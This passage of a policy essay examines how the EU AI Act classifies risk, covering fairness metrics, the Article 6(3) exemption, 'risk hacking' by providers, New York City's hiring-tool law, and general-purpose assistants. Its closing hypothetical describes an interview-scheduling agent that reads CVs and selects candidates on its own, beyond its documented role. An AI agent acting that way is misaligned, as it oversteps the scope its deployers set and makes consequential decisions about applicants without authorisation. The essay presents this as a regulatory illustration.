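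Courts also grade many interferences with rights by how serious they are. Article 52 of the EU Charter allows limits on rights if they have a legal basis, are necessary and proportionate, and leave the essence of the right intact. To decide whether a measure is proportionate, judges must consider how seriously it interferes with the right. Gasiola and colleagues note that a court that puts data protection ahead of a company's freedom to do business in a particular case has ranked the two. If another ruling puts that freedom above a third interest, an observer can begin to build an overall ranking from many such decisions.

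This gives regulators an ordinal scale, which ranks harms by severity but does not measure how much worse one is than another. That is enough for some purposes, but not for weighing severity against probability. Suppose that courts' decisions yield five levels of severity, and a regulator wants to compare a 30 per cent chance of a level-3 harm with a 10 per cent chance of a level-5 harm. If the levels have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the expected harms are 0.9 and 0.5, so the level-3 risk is greater. If they have the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the expected harms are 1.2 and 1.6, so the level-5 risk is greater. Both sets of values fit the courts' ranking, so the regulator cannot use that ranking to choose between them.

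The appeal to courts therefore supports a severity-first rule, which only requires separating more serious harms from less serious ones. It does not justify calculating expected harm, which also requires knowing how much worse one level of harm is than another. Even the order of the levels is less stable than it looks, because judges weigh rights on the facts of each case. A ruling that privacy outweighs security in one setting may not apply in another.

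Some rights are hard even to rank. Human dignity is inviolable under the Charter, and Orwat and colleagues argue that it should not be balanced against other interests. A well-known legal test of dignity, the "object formula", forbids treating a person as a mere object for someone else's purposes. Scoring a person from other people's data might do that, especially if nobody considers the individual. But Orwat and colleagues find that nobody has yet developed the idea into criteria precise enough for risk assessment. The objection to measurement therefore succeeds for dignity, and lawmakers have to decide which uses violate it and forbid them, as the EU partly did with its list of bans.

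### The choices behind a fairness score

Rights that courts do balance raise another difficulty, which Orwat and colleagues call normative ambiguity. People may agree that a risk assessment should cover fairness and still disagree, for legitimate reasons, about what fairness means. Someone has to make a series of value choices before anyone can calculate a fairness score for a hiring tool.

They must first choose a concept of fairness. Many technical measures compare groups, such as men and women, but individual justice requires the employer to consider each applicant's own qualities and circumstances. Orwat and colleagues cite a Finnish case on automated credit decisions. The country's equality tribunal objected to the exclusive use of protected characteristics, but it also criticised judging one person's creditworthiness from statistics about others. A tool that ranks applicants by patterns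 in old hiring records could treat men and women identically as groups and still face the second criticism.

Someone who chooses group fairness must then choose a metric. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, the employer will shortlist 80 people, and its records classify 50 of the men and 30 of the women as qualified. A tool that shortlists those 80 satisfies a metric called equal opportunity, because qualified men and qualified women are equally likely to be shortlisted. Another metric, demographic parity, requires the tool to shortlist the same share of each group. The tool fails it because it shortlists 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women.

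The employer could adjust the tool to shortlist 40 men and 40 women. If the tool still chose qualified people wherever possible, it would select all the qualified women but only four-fifths of the qualified men, and so fail equal opportunity. The employer could satisfy both metrics by selecting 40 qualified men, 24 qualified women and 16 women whom its records classify as unqualified. But then only 64 of the 80 people shortlisted would be qualified according to those records, which illustrates the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

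The records cannot show whether past managers underrated women. If they did, more than 30 women are qualified, but if the records are accurate, demographic parity makes the employer pass over better candidates.

The right trade-off between errors also varies with the setting. In medicine, missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm, whereas in criminal law, convicting an innocent person is usually worse than acquitting a guilty one. Orwat and colleagues therefore doubt that a single metric can serve every area of society. Even within medicine, they note, a group measure may suit managing a hospital, while decisions about a particular patient call for an individual measure.

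Once people agree on a metric, they have to set an acceptable level. In workplace safety, researchers can often relate the dose of a chemical to the illness it causes, and regulators can use that relationship to set a limit. Regulators have no comparable basis for limiting the gap between men and women in a hiring tool's results.

Fairness can still be measured. Every figure in the shortlisting example is exact and would be useful to a court or an auditor. But the example also shows that someone must decide what to measure and how much of it to accept before measurements can be used to classify the tool. Publishing a single score can hide those decisions. It can also draw attention to the data and the algorithm, and away from how recruiters use the ranking or whether they should use one at all.

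Orwat and colleagues are most critical of how the EU AI Act assigns these decisions. Legislatures and the highest courts normally decide when one right must give way to another. Under the Act, lawmakers and the Commission define the risk categories, but providers or the private bodies that write technical standards make much of the decision about how much risk may remain in a particular system. Orwat and colleagues want democratic processes to settle the underlying questions, which would make the choices more legitimate but no easier.

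### Setting the acceptable level before testing

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to separate the value choice from the measurement. A public authority first sets the highest failure rate it will accept (δ) and the range of conditions in which the system must work (ε). Testers then estimate the failure rate within that range and calculate an upper bound on it. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ.

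The main example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The testers take an image that the system classifies correctly and create many slightly altered versions, for instance by adding glare or the effect of a scratched lens. For each version, they record how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. If those values follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to do so, the testers can estimate how often an alteration would produce a mistake. They repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error. They do not need access to the system's inner workings.

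Levy and Perl did not certify a real braking system, but their example illustrates how demanding such a certificate can be. They borrow an aviation standard of no more than one failure in a billion hours. The test estimates mistakes per altered image, so to apply the hourly standard, someone must also estimate how often drivers meet glare or scratches, which again raises the question of which event to count.

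The sampling margin is a bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which links the number of samples to the possible error. At 99 per cent confidence, a margin of *t* requires about 2.3/*t*² samples. That is about 23,000 images for a margin of one percentage point, and about 2.3 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion. The method is practical for modest thresholds, but testers could not reach the aviation figure with it.

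Levy and Perl exclude fairness from their certificate. A similar test of the hiring tool might show that a spelling mistake or a new page layout rarely changes an applicant's score, but it would not show whether the tool consistently scores women too low. The proposal's order of work is more widely useful than its test. An authority could apply the same order to fairness by announcing the largest acceptable gap between men and women before anyone tests a tool. Statisticians could then estimate whether the tool exceeds that gap. Providers would know the threshold in advance, and the public could contest it.

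### Judging scenarios instead of uses

Other scholars want to measure something more specific than the uses in Annex III. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, worked from drafts of the Act and objected that it fixed risk by broad area of use, even though the same system can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another. They adapt a method that researchers use for climate risk, which considers four factors:

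- **Hazard:** the source of the danger, such as outdated training data.
- **Exposure:** the people and rights that the hazard could affect.
- **Vulnerability:** whatever makes them more likely to suffer, such as poverty.
- **Response:** existing protections, such as rules on data quality.

Novelli and colleagues apply the method to software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Biased data and an opaque model are both hazards, and together they are worse than either alone because the opacity makes the bias harder to notice. The risk rises further if judges do not understand the software's limits, and falls if the law forbids using indirect signs of ethnicity such as postcodes. Under this method, the same software could belong to different risk categories in different courts.

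This describes the causes of harm much better than a list of uses can. But a problem arises when Novelli and colleagues turn the description into a category, using a grid with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood. The lowest band runs from 0 to 20 per cent, and within it even a harm of the highest severity counts only as limited risk. A one-in-a-million chance of the gravest harm therefore gets the same class as a 19 per cent chance of it. A regulator that puts severity first would reject that result. Novelli and colleagues accept that others might fill in the grid differently.

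They then check the category with a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Suppose that the draft law bans the prediction software. The formula weighs what the ban costs public safety against what it protects, which in their example is the principle that people should be punished only for their own guilt:

weight = (interference with safety × general importance of safety) ÷ (importance of protecting the guilt principle here × its general importance)

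With their illustrative scores, the result is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4. They suggest that a result between 1 and 4 is proportionate, so the ban just passes. The score for the general importance of the guilt principle is a judgement that no experiment can check, and lowering it by one step on their scale, from 4 to 2, raises the result to 8, so the ban fails.

Novelli and colleagues call their approach semi-quantitative and acknowledge that nobody can assign compulsory numbers to EU rights in advance. The formula is best understood as a way to record judgements. An official who uses it must state how important each interest is, so critics can see which judgement produced the result.

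Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, set out a qualitative version. Two of them, Novelli and Rotolo, also worked on the climate-based method. An assessor divides a general scenario, such as AI in policing, into specific ones, such as facial recognition or the evaluation of evidence. For each, the assessor asks whether the use would break a legal duty and which rights it would help or harm. New facts about a deployment can overturn the conclusions. This approach resembles legal reasoning more closely than a grid does, but the group leaves a formal model and working algorithms for later research.

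Both methods are less predictable than fixed categories, because a company would have to analyse every setting in which a customer might use its tool. Novelli and colleagues concede that detailed scenarios may deter investment at first. They suggest that EU institutions specify the main risk factors for each listed area, which would keep the existing categories and make assessment within them more precise.

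### Is an acceptable risk enough for trust?

The EU also wants AI to be trustworthy, which better risk assessment would not establish on its own. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk by counting a system as trustworthy if an assessment found its remaining risks acceptable. Their analysis concerns AI in public services, where people often cannot choose another provider.

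Laux and colleagues use "trustworthy" to mean that people's trust would be well placed. This depends on both the software and the institution using it, and it can change over time. They mention a Dutch system that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods and a Danish one that profiled families to identify vulnerable children. The people affected could not have learned from a low error rate whether officials would explain a decision, correct a mistake or stop using the system if it caused harm. Laux and colleagues therefore think institutions must maintain trustworthiness through continuing checks, communication and accountability. An assessment before sale can contribute only part of it.

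They also object that, under the proposal, developers would mostly decide whether risks were acceptable, because lawmakers assumed that developers had the necessary expertise. The people subject to a system's decisions had no defined role. Article 85 of the final Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority if they believe that someone has broken the rules, but by then others have decided how much risk is acceptable.

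Research on public attitudes finds that trust in institutions and acceptance of risk tend to go together, but Laux and colleagues report that it is unclear which causes the other. If people accept a technology's risks because they trust its regulators, the EU must earn trust in its system of assessments before those assessments can increase trust in AI.

Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, interpret the Act more favourably, as a division of labour in which certification substitutes for knowledge that most people lack. High-risk systems that conform to the Act carry the CE marking, already familiar from toys and electrical goods, and regulators oversee the certification. Few people can inspect a lift before they step into it, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to do so before trusting it.

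People rely on substitutes for trustworthiness all the time, so being a substitute is not in itself a flaw in an assessment. But substitutes work best when their failures become known. An accident may reveal that an inspector was wrong to approve a lift, whereas a provider's mistaken assessment of its own CV-ranking system may never come to light.

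## Do people put the same system in the same category, and can firms avoid one?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider first classifies its own system, and for most uses in Annex III no outside body checks that classification before sale. The categories can work as intended only if providers who try to classify their systems correctly usually do, and if providers usually can't escape a category they want to avoid. Several studies bear on the first condition, but the evidence on the second comes mainly from a New York City hiring law, because the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply.

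### How many systems are high-risk?

appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) is an early count, made while the EU was still negotiating the Act. Researchers at appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, sorted 106 systems under the draft texts. They found 18 per cent high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not place the other 40 per cent. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. Most of the doubtful cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety. Legislators later changed the criteria, so these figures describe the drafts and not the law.

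The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a larger study, applies the final Act to descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 German start-ups. Five language models classified each use by majority vote, and two human reviewers checked the results. The reviewers could not classify 69 firms. Of the remaining 559, they judged 142 (25.4 per cent) to be high-risk. Another 147 had only transparency duties, 270 were in neither group, and none had a banned product. The high-risk share of all 628 firms is between 22.6 per cent, if none of the 69 unclassified firms is high-risk, and 33.6 per cent, if all of them are.

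The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 per cent does not apply to German AI start-ups. But the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, whereas the institute counted firms and classed each one by its riskiest use. The start-ups had about four uses each on average. If 7 per cent of all uses were high-risk and these were spread at random over firms with four uses each, about 25 per cent of firms would have at least one (1 − 0.93⁴). The institute could therefore have found what it did even if the Commission's estimate were right.

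In reality, a firm's products tend to be similar. A company that sells one hiring tool will probably sell another, so high-risk uses are likely to cluster in fewer firms, and their share of all uses is probably higher than 7 per cent. If each firm's uses all belonged to a single class, the share would be about 25 per cent. The institute's firm-level totals are compatible with any share from slightly below 7 per cent to about 25 per cent. They are more useful to supervisors, who need to know how many companies will have high-risk duties.

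The sample also differs from the wider market. Founders had either applied to join the institute's directory of start-ups or been nominated by its partners, mainly venture capital firms and technology companies. AI had to be central to the business or play a significant part in it. A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool for its own use would not appear.

Some of the 142 firms may turn out not to be high-risk. The researchers did not consider the exemptions in Article 6(3), because the Commission had not yet explained how to apply them. They expected the 2026 amendment to change only the dates, but it also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". On the other hand, a start-up's website may leave out the use that would put it in a stricter class.

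### Why some systems are hard to place

In some of the 69 unsettled cases, the researchers lacked a fact they needed to classify the system. One start-up sold software that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries, and its class depended on whether the software performed a safety function. Another start-up's software tracked people's movements on video for sports clubs and medical clinics, and the description did not make clear whether it could also identify them. The provider would know the answer in both cases, so classifying the system would be easier for the firm than it was for the researchers.

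Other cases would be difficult for the provider too, because the class depends on how customers use the system. The institute's reviewers thought that software predicting when a machine needs repair might be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, which can be critical infrastructure. They also thought that a tool that plans staff shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. A small product update could therefore change its class.

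The unsettled share was 11 per cent in the 2026 study, compared with 40 per cent in 2023. The studies used different samples and methods, and one counted systems while the other counted firms, so the difference does not show that the final text is much clearer than the drafts.

### Where reviewers and language models disagreed

The institute published the models' labels beside the reviewers' final decisions, which gives a rare view of how classifications change on a second look.

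| Reviewers' final class | Models chose high-risk | Models chose transparency duties | Models chose low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (142 firms) | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties (147 firms) | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk (270 firms) | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The reviewers kept the models' label for 501 of the 559 firms, or 89.6 per cent. Of their 58 corrections, 55 moved a firm out of the high-risk class and none moved a firm into it. The models alone would have classed 197 firms, or 35 per cent, as high-risk, so the headline figure depends heavily on the human review.

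The agreement rate is probably inflated, because the reviewers started from the models' labels and only had to decide whether to accept them, and people who see a suggested answer often lean towards it. Reviewers who classified the firms from scratch might have disagreed with the models more often and found high-risk firms that the models missed. The institute says it chose a light method because it wanted an exploratory map of the sector. The two reviewers checked the labels separately and discussed any disagreements, but the institute does not report how often they disagreed with each other.

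### What practitioners misread

The reviewers in Germany were specialists, but in many companies the first person to classify a system will be an engineer or a product manager. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 such people at a company with more than 100,000 employees. They built a web tool that turns the Act's criteria into a series of questions, and participants used it to classify AI systems they knew from their work. At least two researchers watched each of the first 11 participants, whose projects included software that searches video from train cameras for fights and a chatbot that answers staff questions about cybersecurity. The other 67 worked alone while the tool recorded their clicks.

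Some participants in the observed group struggled to decide whether their software was an "AI system" at all. The Commission has since published guidelines on that definition, but Schnitzer and colleagues point out that these exclude some systems for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns without specifying how limited that capacity must be.

The term "safety component" caused trouble for a different reason. The EU's machinery regulation defines it differently, so someone who knows that regulation well can apply the wrong definition without noticing. Participants also misread the questions about banned practices. Several considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was intended to do.

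The product route to high-risk status was one of the biggest obstacles, because a person has to know the scope and procedures of each relevant law in Annex I to tell whether an outside body must check the product. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 said particular questions were difficult, and 9 mentioned this one.

Participants opened definitions and worked examples most often, while links to the text of the Act were the least useful kind of help. Only about 9 per cent of the unobserved group clicked for an expert's contact details, yet the group rated access to an expert more highly than any other kind of help. Schnitzer and colleagues infer that people rarely need an expert but value one greatly when they do. Participants were more confident when they could state exactly what their system was for, and less confident when it was still in development or had many functions.

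However, people can be confident and still classify a system wrongly. Schnitzer and colleagues saw several misclassifications but did not report an error rate. Because participants brought their own systems, the study could not show how often two people would put the same system in the same category. To test this directly, researchers could give many people the same set of system descriptions, have them classify each system separately, and publish how often they agreed. Until someone does that for the final Act, the evidence shows that particular parts of classification are difficult, but not how inconsistent classification is overall.

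### Can a language model do the classifying?

If people need expensive experts to classify AI systems, a language model might be a cheaper substitute. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested one against labels fixed in advance. They had a language model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit one of four levels: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. They then gave a second model each description and relevant articles of the Act, and asked it to name the level.

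They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The model scored 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones, but only 0.65 for limited risk and 0.45 for minimal risk. It recognised 29 per cent of the minimal-risk systems and used the limited-risk label far too often.

The high scores may partly reflect easy questions, since the instructions for describing prohibited systems required each system to break the law clearly. Some of the poor scores may come from the benchmark, because Davvetas and colleagues defined limited risk partly by Article 10, a data governance rule for high-risk systems. They also say legal experts still need to validate the dataset.

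Much stronger language models have appeared since both studies, so these results probably understate what AI can now do. But even an excellent model cannot work out whether battery software performs a safety function if nobody has provided that information, and it cannot settle the meaning of a legal term on which the Court of Justice has not yet ruled.

The models in the German study mostly erred towards the stricter class, and the benchmark model's difficulty with minimal risk suggests the same tendency. Providers have a financial reason to err towards a less strict one. According to a 2021 study for the Commission, cited by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. The estimate predates the final Act, but it gives an idea of what a start-up might save by staying out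 of the high-risk category.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The most direct way out is one that the Act itself provides. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To use this exemption, the provider must show that the system is intended for at least one of four purposes:

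- **A narrow procedural task**, such as finding duplicate job applications.
- **Improving the result of work that a person has already completed**, such as polishing the language of a recruiter's finished report.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them**, such as checking whether a manager's ratings have become unusually harsh. The system must not be meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
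- **Preparing for an assessment**, such as translating application documents before a recruiter reads them.

The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which are always high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. The CV-ranking tool evaluates applicants from their personal data, so its provider cannot claim the exemption by calling the ranking a preparatory task.

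The boundary is less clear for simpler tools. A program that copies degree titles from CVs into a table does not seem to evaluate applicants, but it probably does if it also moves those without a degree to the bottom. *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, an account of the draft guidelines by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists the Commission's examples of exempt work: classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations. In all three, the system does not assess the individual case or affect the content of the final decision.

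The provider carries out this assessment itself. It must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and show them to the national authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement for exempt systems, but the legislators kept it in the 2026 amendment. The register lets authorities see which providers have used the exemption. Without it, they would have to find the systems themselves.

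Providers have to register only if they accept that their system's use is in Annex III and then claim the exemption. A provider who decides that its software is not an AI system, or that its use is not in Annex III, does not have to register.

### Risk hacking and other ways to change category

Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for what may happen when the law lets companies decide how to measure risk. Because probability and severity have many possible meanings, a provider can choose a reading of risk that puts its system in a lower class. It could do this under the exemption in Article 6(3) or the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which depends partly on whether significant harm is reasonably likely.

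They also describe a perverse incentive to collect less data, since a provider that counts only observed harms can report a probability of zero if it finds none in testing. Suppose a program that extracts qualifications from CVs loses a foreign degree in one of every 200 applications. If the provider tests it on 100 applications, the chance of seeing no error is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 per cent. With 1,000 applications, the chance falls below 1 per cent. A provider that runs the smaller test is therefore much more likely to be able to claim that the program poses no significant risk while reporting its results truthfully.

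Companies can also change a system's category without calculating anything. A provider could rewrite its marketing so that a tool for "selecting" candidates becomes a tool for "organising" applications. It could split the ranking tool into one program that summarises CVs and another that sorts the summaries, and describe each as preparatory. Or it could replace the trained model with the fixed-points spreadsheet, which is outside the Act.

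Some of these changes are legitimate. If the company removes the ranking function and sells only the part that finds duplicates, the law has discouraged a risky use without undermining its own purpose. The problem arises when the company changes the description or the technique but applicants face the same danger as before.

The Commission's draft guidelines would treat several AI systems as one if their combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, according to the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry's statement on the draft (July 2026). The chamber accepts that preventing circumvention is a legitimate aim but considers the approach too broad. It gives the example of AI agents from different vendors that pass documents to one another while a person makes the final decision. The objection has some force, because a vendor may not know what the other programs do.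 But if the Commission assessed each program separately, a company could avoid the category just by splitting its software into separate programs.

Risk hacking under the EU AI Act is still a prediction because the Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force. A comparable New York City law is already in force.

### What happened in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it each year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city.

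The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool meets the test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that gives a CV score and an interview equal weight can therefore conclude that the law does not apply. The employer decides this itself and does not have to report the decision to anyone.

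In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent).

An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its recruiters' judgement counts for as much as the score, or may be ignoring its duties. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which of these is true, and they do not conclude that every employer that published nothing broke the law.

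The published audits were also unusually favourable. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate, so a tool that selects 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men has a ratio of 0.6 for women. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups similarly, but Wright and colleagues suggest that the results may instead reflect employers' discretion over what to publish. An employer with a poor result has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

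The Office of the New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools in the first two years. It reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools did not reach the department.

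The difference between 1 and 17 shows that two public bodies can look at the same companies under the same law and reach very different conclusions. It does not prove that 16 companies escaped punishment, because the state auditors could not be certain that the law covered each tool either. Relying on complaints made the problem worse, since applicants who never receive a notice are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

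The EU AI Act should perform better than New York's law in some respects. It places the main duties on the provider, which knows the software better than an employer does. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system, whereas a New York employer can decide that the law doesn't apply without telling anyone. The possible fines are also far larger than New York's, which are at most $1,500 per violation, although each day of use can count separately. The Act is most like New York's law when providers decide that their systems are not on the Annex III list at all, because they leave no more public trace than the New York employers who published nothing.

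### How far can guidance and penalties help?

Defenders of the categories can reply that these problems arise because the law is new, and that guidance will reduce honest mistakes while penalties deter deliberate misclassification. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline and released a draft for consultation on 19 May, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but the guidelines were still a draft in early December.

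Even so, the draft offers the kind of help that practitioners used most. The European Commission tried to include examples for every area and use in Annex III, showing both systems that should be high-risk and systems that should not. Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities have reason to follow the guidelines even though they are not binding. The examples should therefore make classification more consistent for products that resemble them. If the Commission adopts the final version on time, providers of Annex III systems will have about eleven months to use it before their duties begin.

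The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry still finds important parts of the draft unclear. It objects that "material influence", on which the exemption depends, remains vague. It also asks when software that predicts repairs stops being an efficiency tool and becomes a safety function, much the same question the German reviewers faced with wind turbines. The chamber wants checklists, templates and more examples of systems that are not high-risk, so that small companies can classify their products with some certainty.

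The chamber also argues that decision-support tools should generally not be high-risk if they remain under meaningful human oversight, which would make avoidance easier. The provider of the CV-ranking tool could then claim that it is not high-risk because recruiters are free to ignore the ranking. New York's law already leaves room for a similar argument, and as a result outsiders could not tell who had to comply. The Commission's draft avoids this problem because its test is whether the score is a primary input to the decision, even if a person can override it.

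Detailed guidance can help evasive providers as well as honest ones, because it shows them which words describe an exempt system. The authorities therefore also need the power to check whether a provider's description is accurate. Under Article 80 of the Act, a national authority that has good reason to doubt a provider's use of the exemption can evaluate the system and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. If the authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid those requirements, it can also fine the provider. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

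That lower limit weakens the deterrent for the firms in the German study. Suppose a start-up with 50 employees has a turnover of €5 million. Its maximum fine would be €150,000, which is less than the lowest estimate of its first-year compliance costs. Even if the authority were certain to catch it, avoidance would still be profitable if the fine were the only penalty. The start-up would have more to fear from an order to withdraw its product or from losing customers, and both depend on someone noticing the system.

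The German chamber wants authorities to punish only deliberate misrepresentation, and to let companies rely on self-assessments documented openly and in good faith. This would reasonably protect a small firm that misunderstands "safety component", as experienced engineers did in Schnitzer's study. But it would rarely punish risk hacking, in which a provider describes its system accurately and then chooses a convenient way to measure the risk. Authorities could prevent much of this without fining honest firms if the Commission specified how providers must estimate risk, including how many cases they must test, before they may claim the exemption.

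## Do categories based on intended use fit general-purpose models and agents?

Even an honest provider can struggle to classify a product that has thousands of uses. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that runs on a large language model. A recruiter asks it to rank 40 applicants, a colleague asks it about his chest pain, and a programmer has it write code. If the company sold a separate program for each task, the ranking program would be high-risk under Annex III. The medical program would be high-risk if it legally counted as a medical device that an outside body must check, and the coding program would probably not be high-risk. But the company sells a single product, and its category depends on the product's intended use.

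### What depends on intended purpose

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for a system, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in instructions, marketing and technical documentation. This description largely determines whether a system is high-risk. Gasiola and colleagues explain that the requirements for a high-risk system also vary with its intended purpose and particular risks. For instance, the provider of a CV ranker cannot decide how accurate the ranking must be before deciding what employers will use the ranking for.

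It is reasonable to rely on the provider's description because it exists before the product goes on sale, when nobody can yet observe how customers use it, and because an authority can compare it with the provider's advertising. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". But misuse is by definition use outside the intended purpose, so it does not by itself make a system high-risk.

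*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes nine common kinds of AI agent, most of which share the same design, a language model that can operate other software. An agent that screens CVs is subject to the full set of high-risk duties, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties. The difference is reasonable, since a bad summary rarely causes anyone to lose a job. But it creates a problem for a company that sells a general platform and cannot predict how customers will use it. Nannini and colleagues think such a company should either rule out sensitive uses, both by contract and by technical means, or design the platform for the strictest category it can foresee.

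### The Commission's draft rule

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful across many contexts and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude a use that the provider's examples or advertising promote.

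In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) welcome the clarification. It had been unclear whether a provider could stay out of the category by how it described its product, or whether authorities could consider how people actually used it.

The rule gives different results for the same office assistant:

| What the provider publishes | Class under the draft |
|---|---|
| Advertisements promise help with any task at work, and the terms set no limits | High-risk |
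| The terms forbid use in recruitment, but the website shows a recruiter ranking CVs | High-risk |
| Every document limits the assistant to drafting and translation and excludes all high-risk uses, with no examples to the contrary | Not high-risk |

The assistant in the last row will still rank applicants if a recruiter pastes in their CVs. The draft requires the provider to state limits clearly and consistently in its materials, but it does not require the provider to block the excluded uses.

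Gardhouse and colleagues read the draft more strictly. They think a disclaimer also fails if the provider's materials suggest that the system can handle high-risk uses and that customers are likely to try them. Almost any capable assistant can rank CVs, so few providers could then avoid the high-risk category. The Commission's wording fits the less strict reading better. It mentions feasible uses when it discusses providers that set no consistent limits, whereas a disclaimer fails if the provider's presentation "effectively provides for or promotes" the excluded uses. The Commission could clarify this with one sentence in the final guidelines.

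On the narrower reading, the rule covers nearly every general-purpose assistant by default but lets most of them leave the high-risk category. A small firm that sells a writing assistant "for any document" would be in that category because teachers could mark essays with it. The firm could leave by rewriting its website and terms, and most providers will probably do the same because it costs far less than meeting the high-risk requirements. The rule would still stop a company from advertising to recruiters while disclaiming responsibility for recruitment, but it would do less about recruiters who use the assistant anyway.

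Article 25 of the Act covers some of those recruiters, because a customer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Suppose 200,000 companies in the EU use the assistant and one in a hundred ranks applicants with it. Authorities have one provider to supervise if the assistant's maker doesn't exclude recruitment, but there could be 2,000 new providers if it does. Most would be employers that know little about how the software works, and they would add considerably to the work of the small supervisory teams the Commission expected.

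These employers may also get little help from the original provider. Under Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, the original provider must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this duty does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A provider that excludes high-risk uses can therefore keep its assistant out of the high-risk category and also avoid having to help an employer who ignores the exclusion.

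It is unclear whether pasting CVs into a chat window "modifies" an intended purpose. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper presenting a safety benchmark for agents, discusses an employee who filters job applications with a general-purpose agent. It concludes that someone must be a high-risk provider and assigns the duties to the agent's maker. That follows if the maker did not exclude recruitment, but if the maker consistently excluded it, the employer may be the provider, or there may be no high-risk provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

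### Agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, sending emails or running code, with little human involvement. The Act does not mention agents, but Nannini et al. and Gardhouse et al. agree that agents generally meet its definition of an AI system, and that they are high-risk only if their use is high-risk.

An agent may choose a step that nobody had in mind. Suppose an employer uses an agent only to schedule job interviews, which the Commission gives as an example of exempt work. A manager tells it to arrange interviews for Friday, but 60 people have applied and there are eight slots. The agent reads the CVs, picks eight applicants and sends the invitations. It is documented as a scheduling tool, but it has selected candidates, which is a high-risk use.

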